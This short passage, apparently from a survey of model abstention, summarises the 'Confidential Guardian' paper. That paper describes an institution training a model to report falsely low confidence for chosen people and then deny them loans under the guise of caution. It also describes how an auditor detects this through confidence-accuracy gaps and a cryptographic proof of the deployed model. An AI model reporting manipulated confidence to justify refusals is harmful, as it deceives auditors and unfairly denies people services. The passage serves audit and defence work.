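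The operator of a system can abuse abstention too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a dishonest institution could train a model to report artificially low confidence for chosen people, and then refuse them a loan, for instance, under the guise of caution. The model's predictions remain accurate, so the abuse is hard to notice from its error rate. But for those people, the model's reported confidence is far lower than its accuracy. An auditor can look for that difference using a separate set of labelled cases, provided that the institution can't substitute another model for the audit. The paper therefore adds a cryptographic proof that the reported confidence comes from the model in use.
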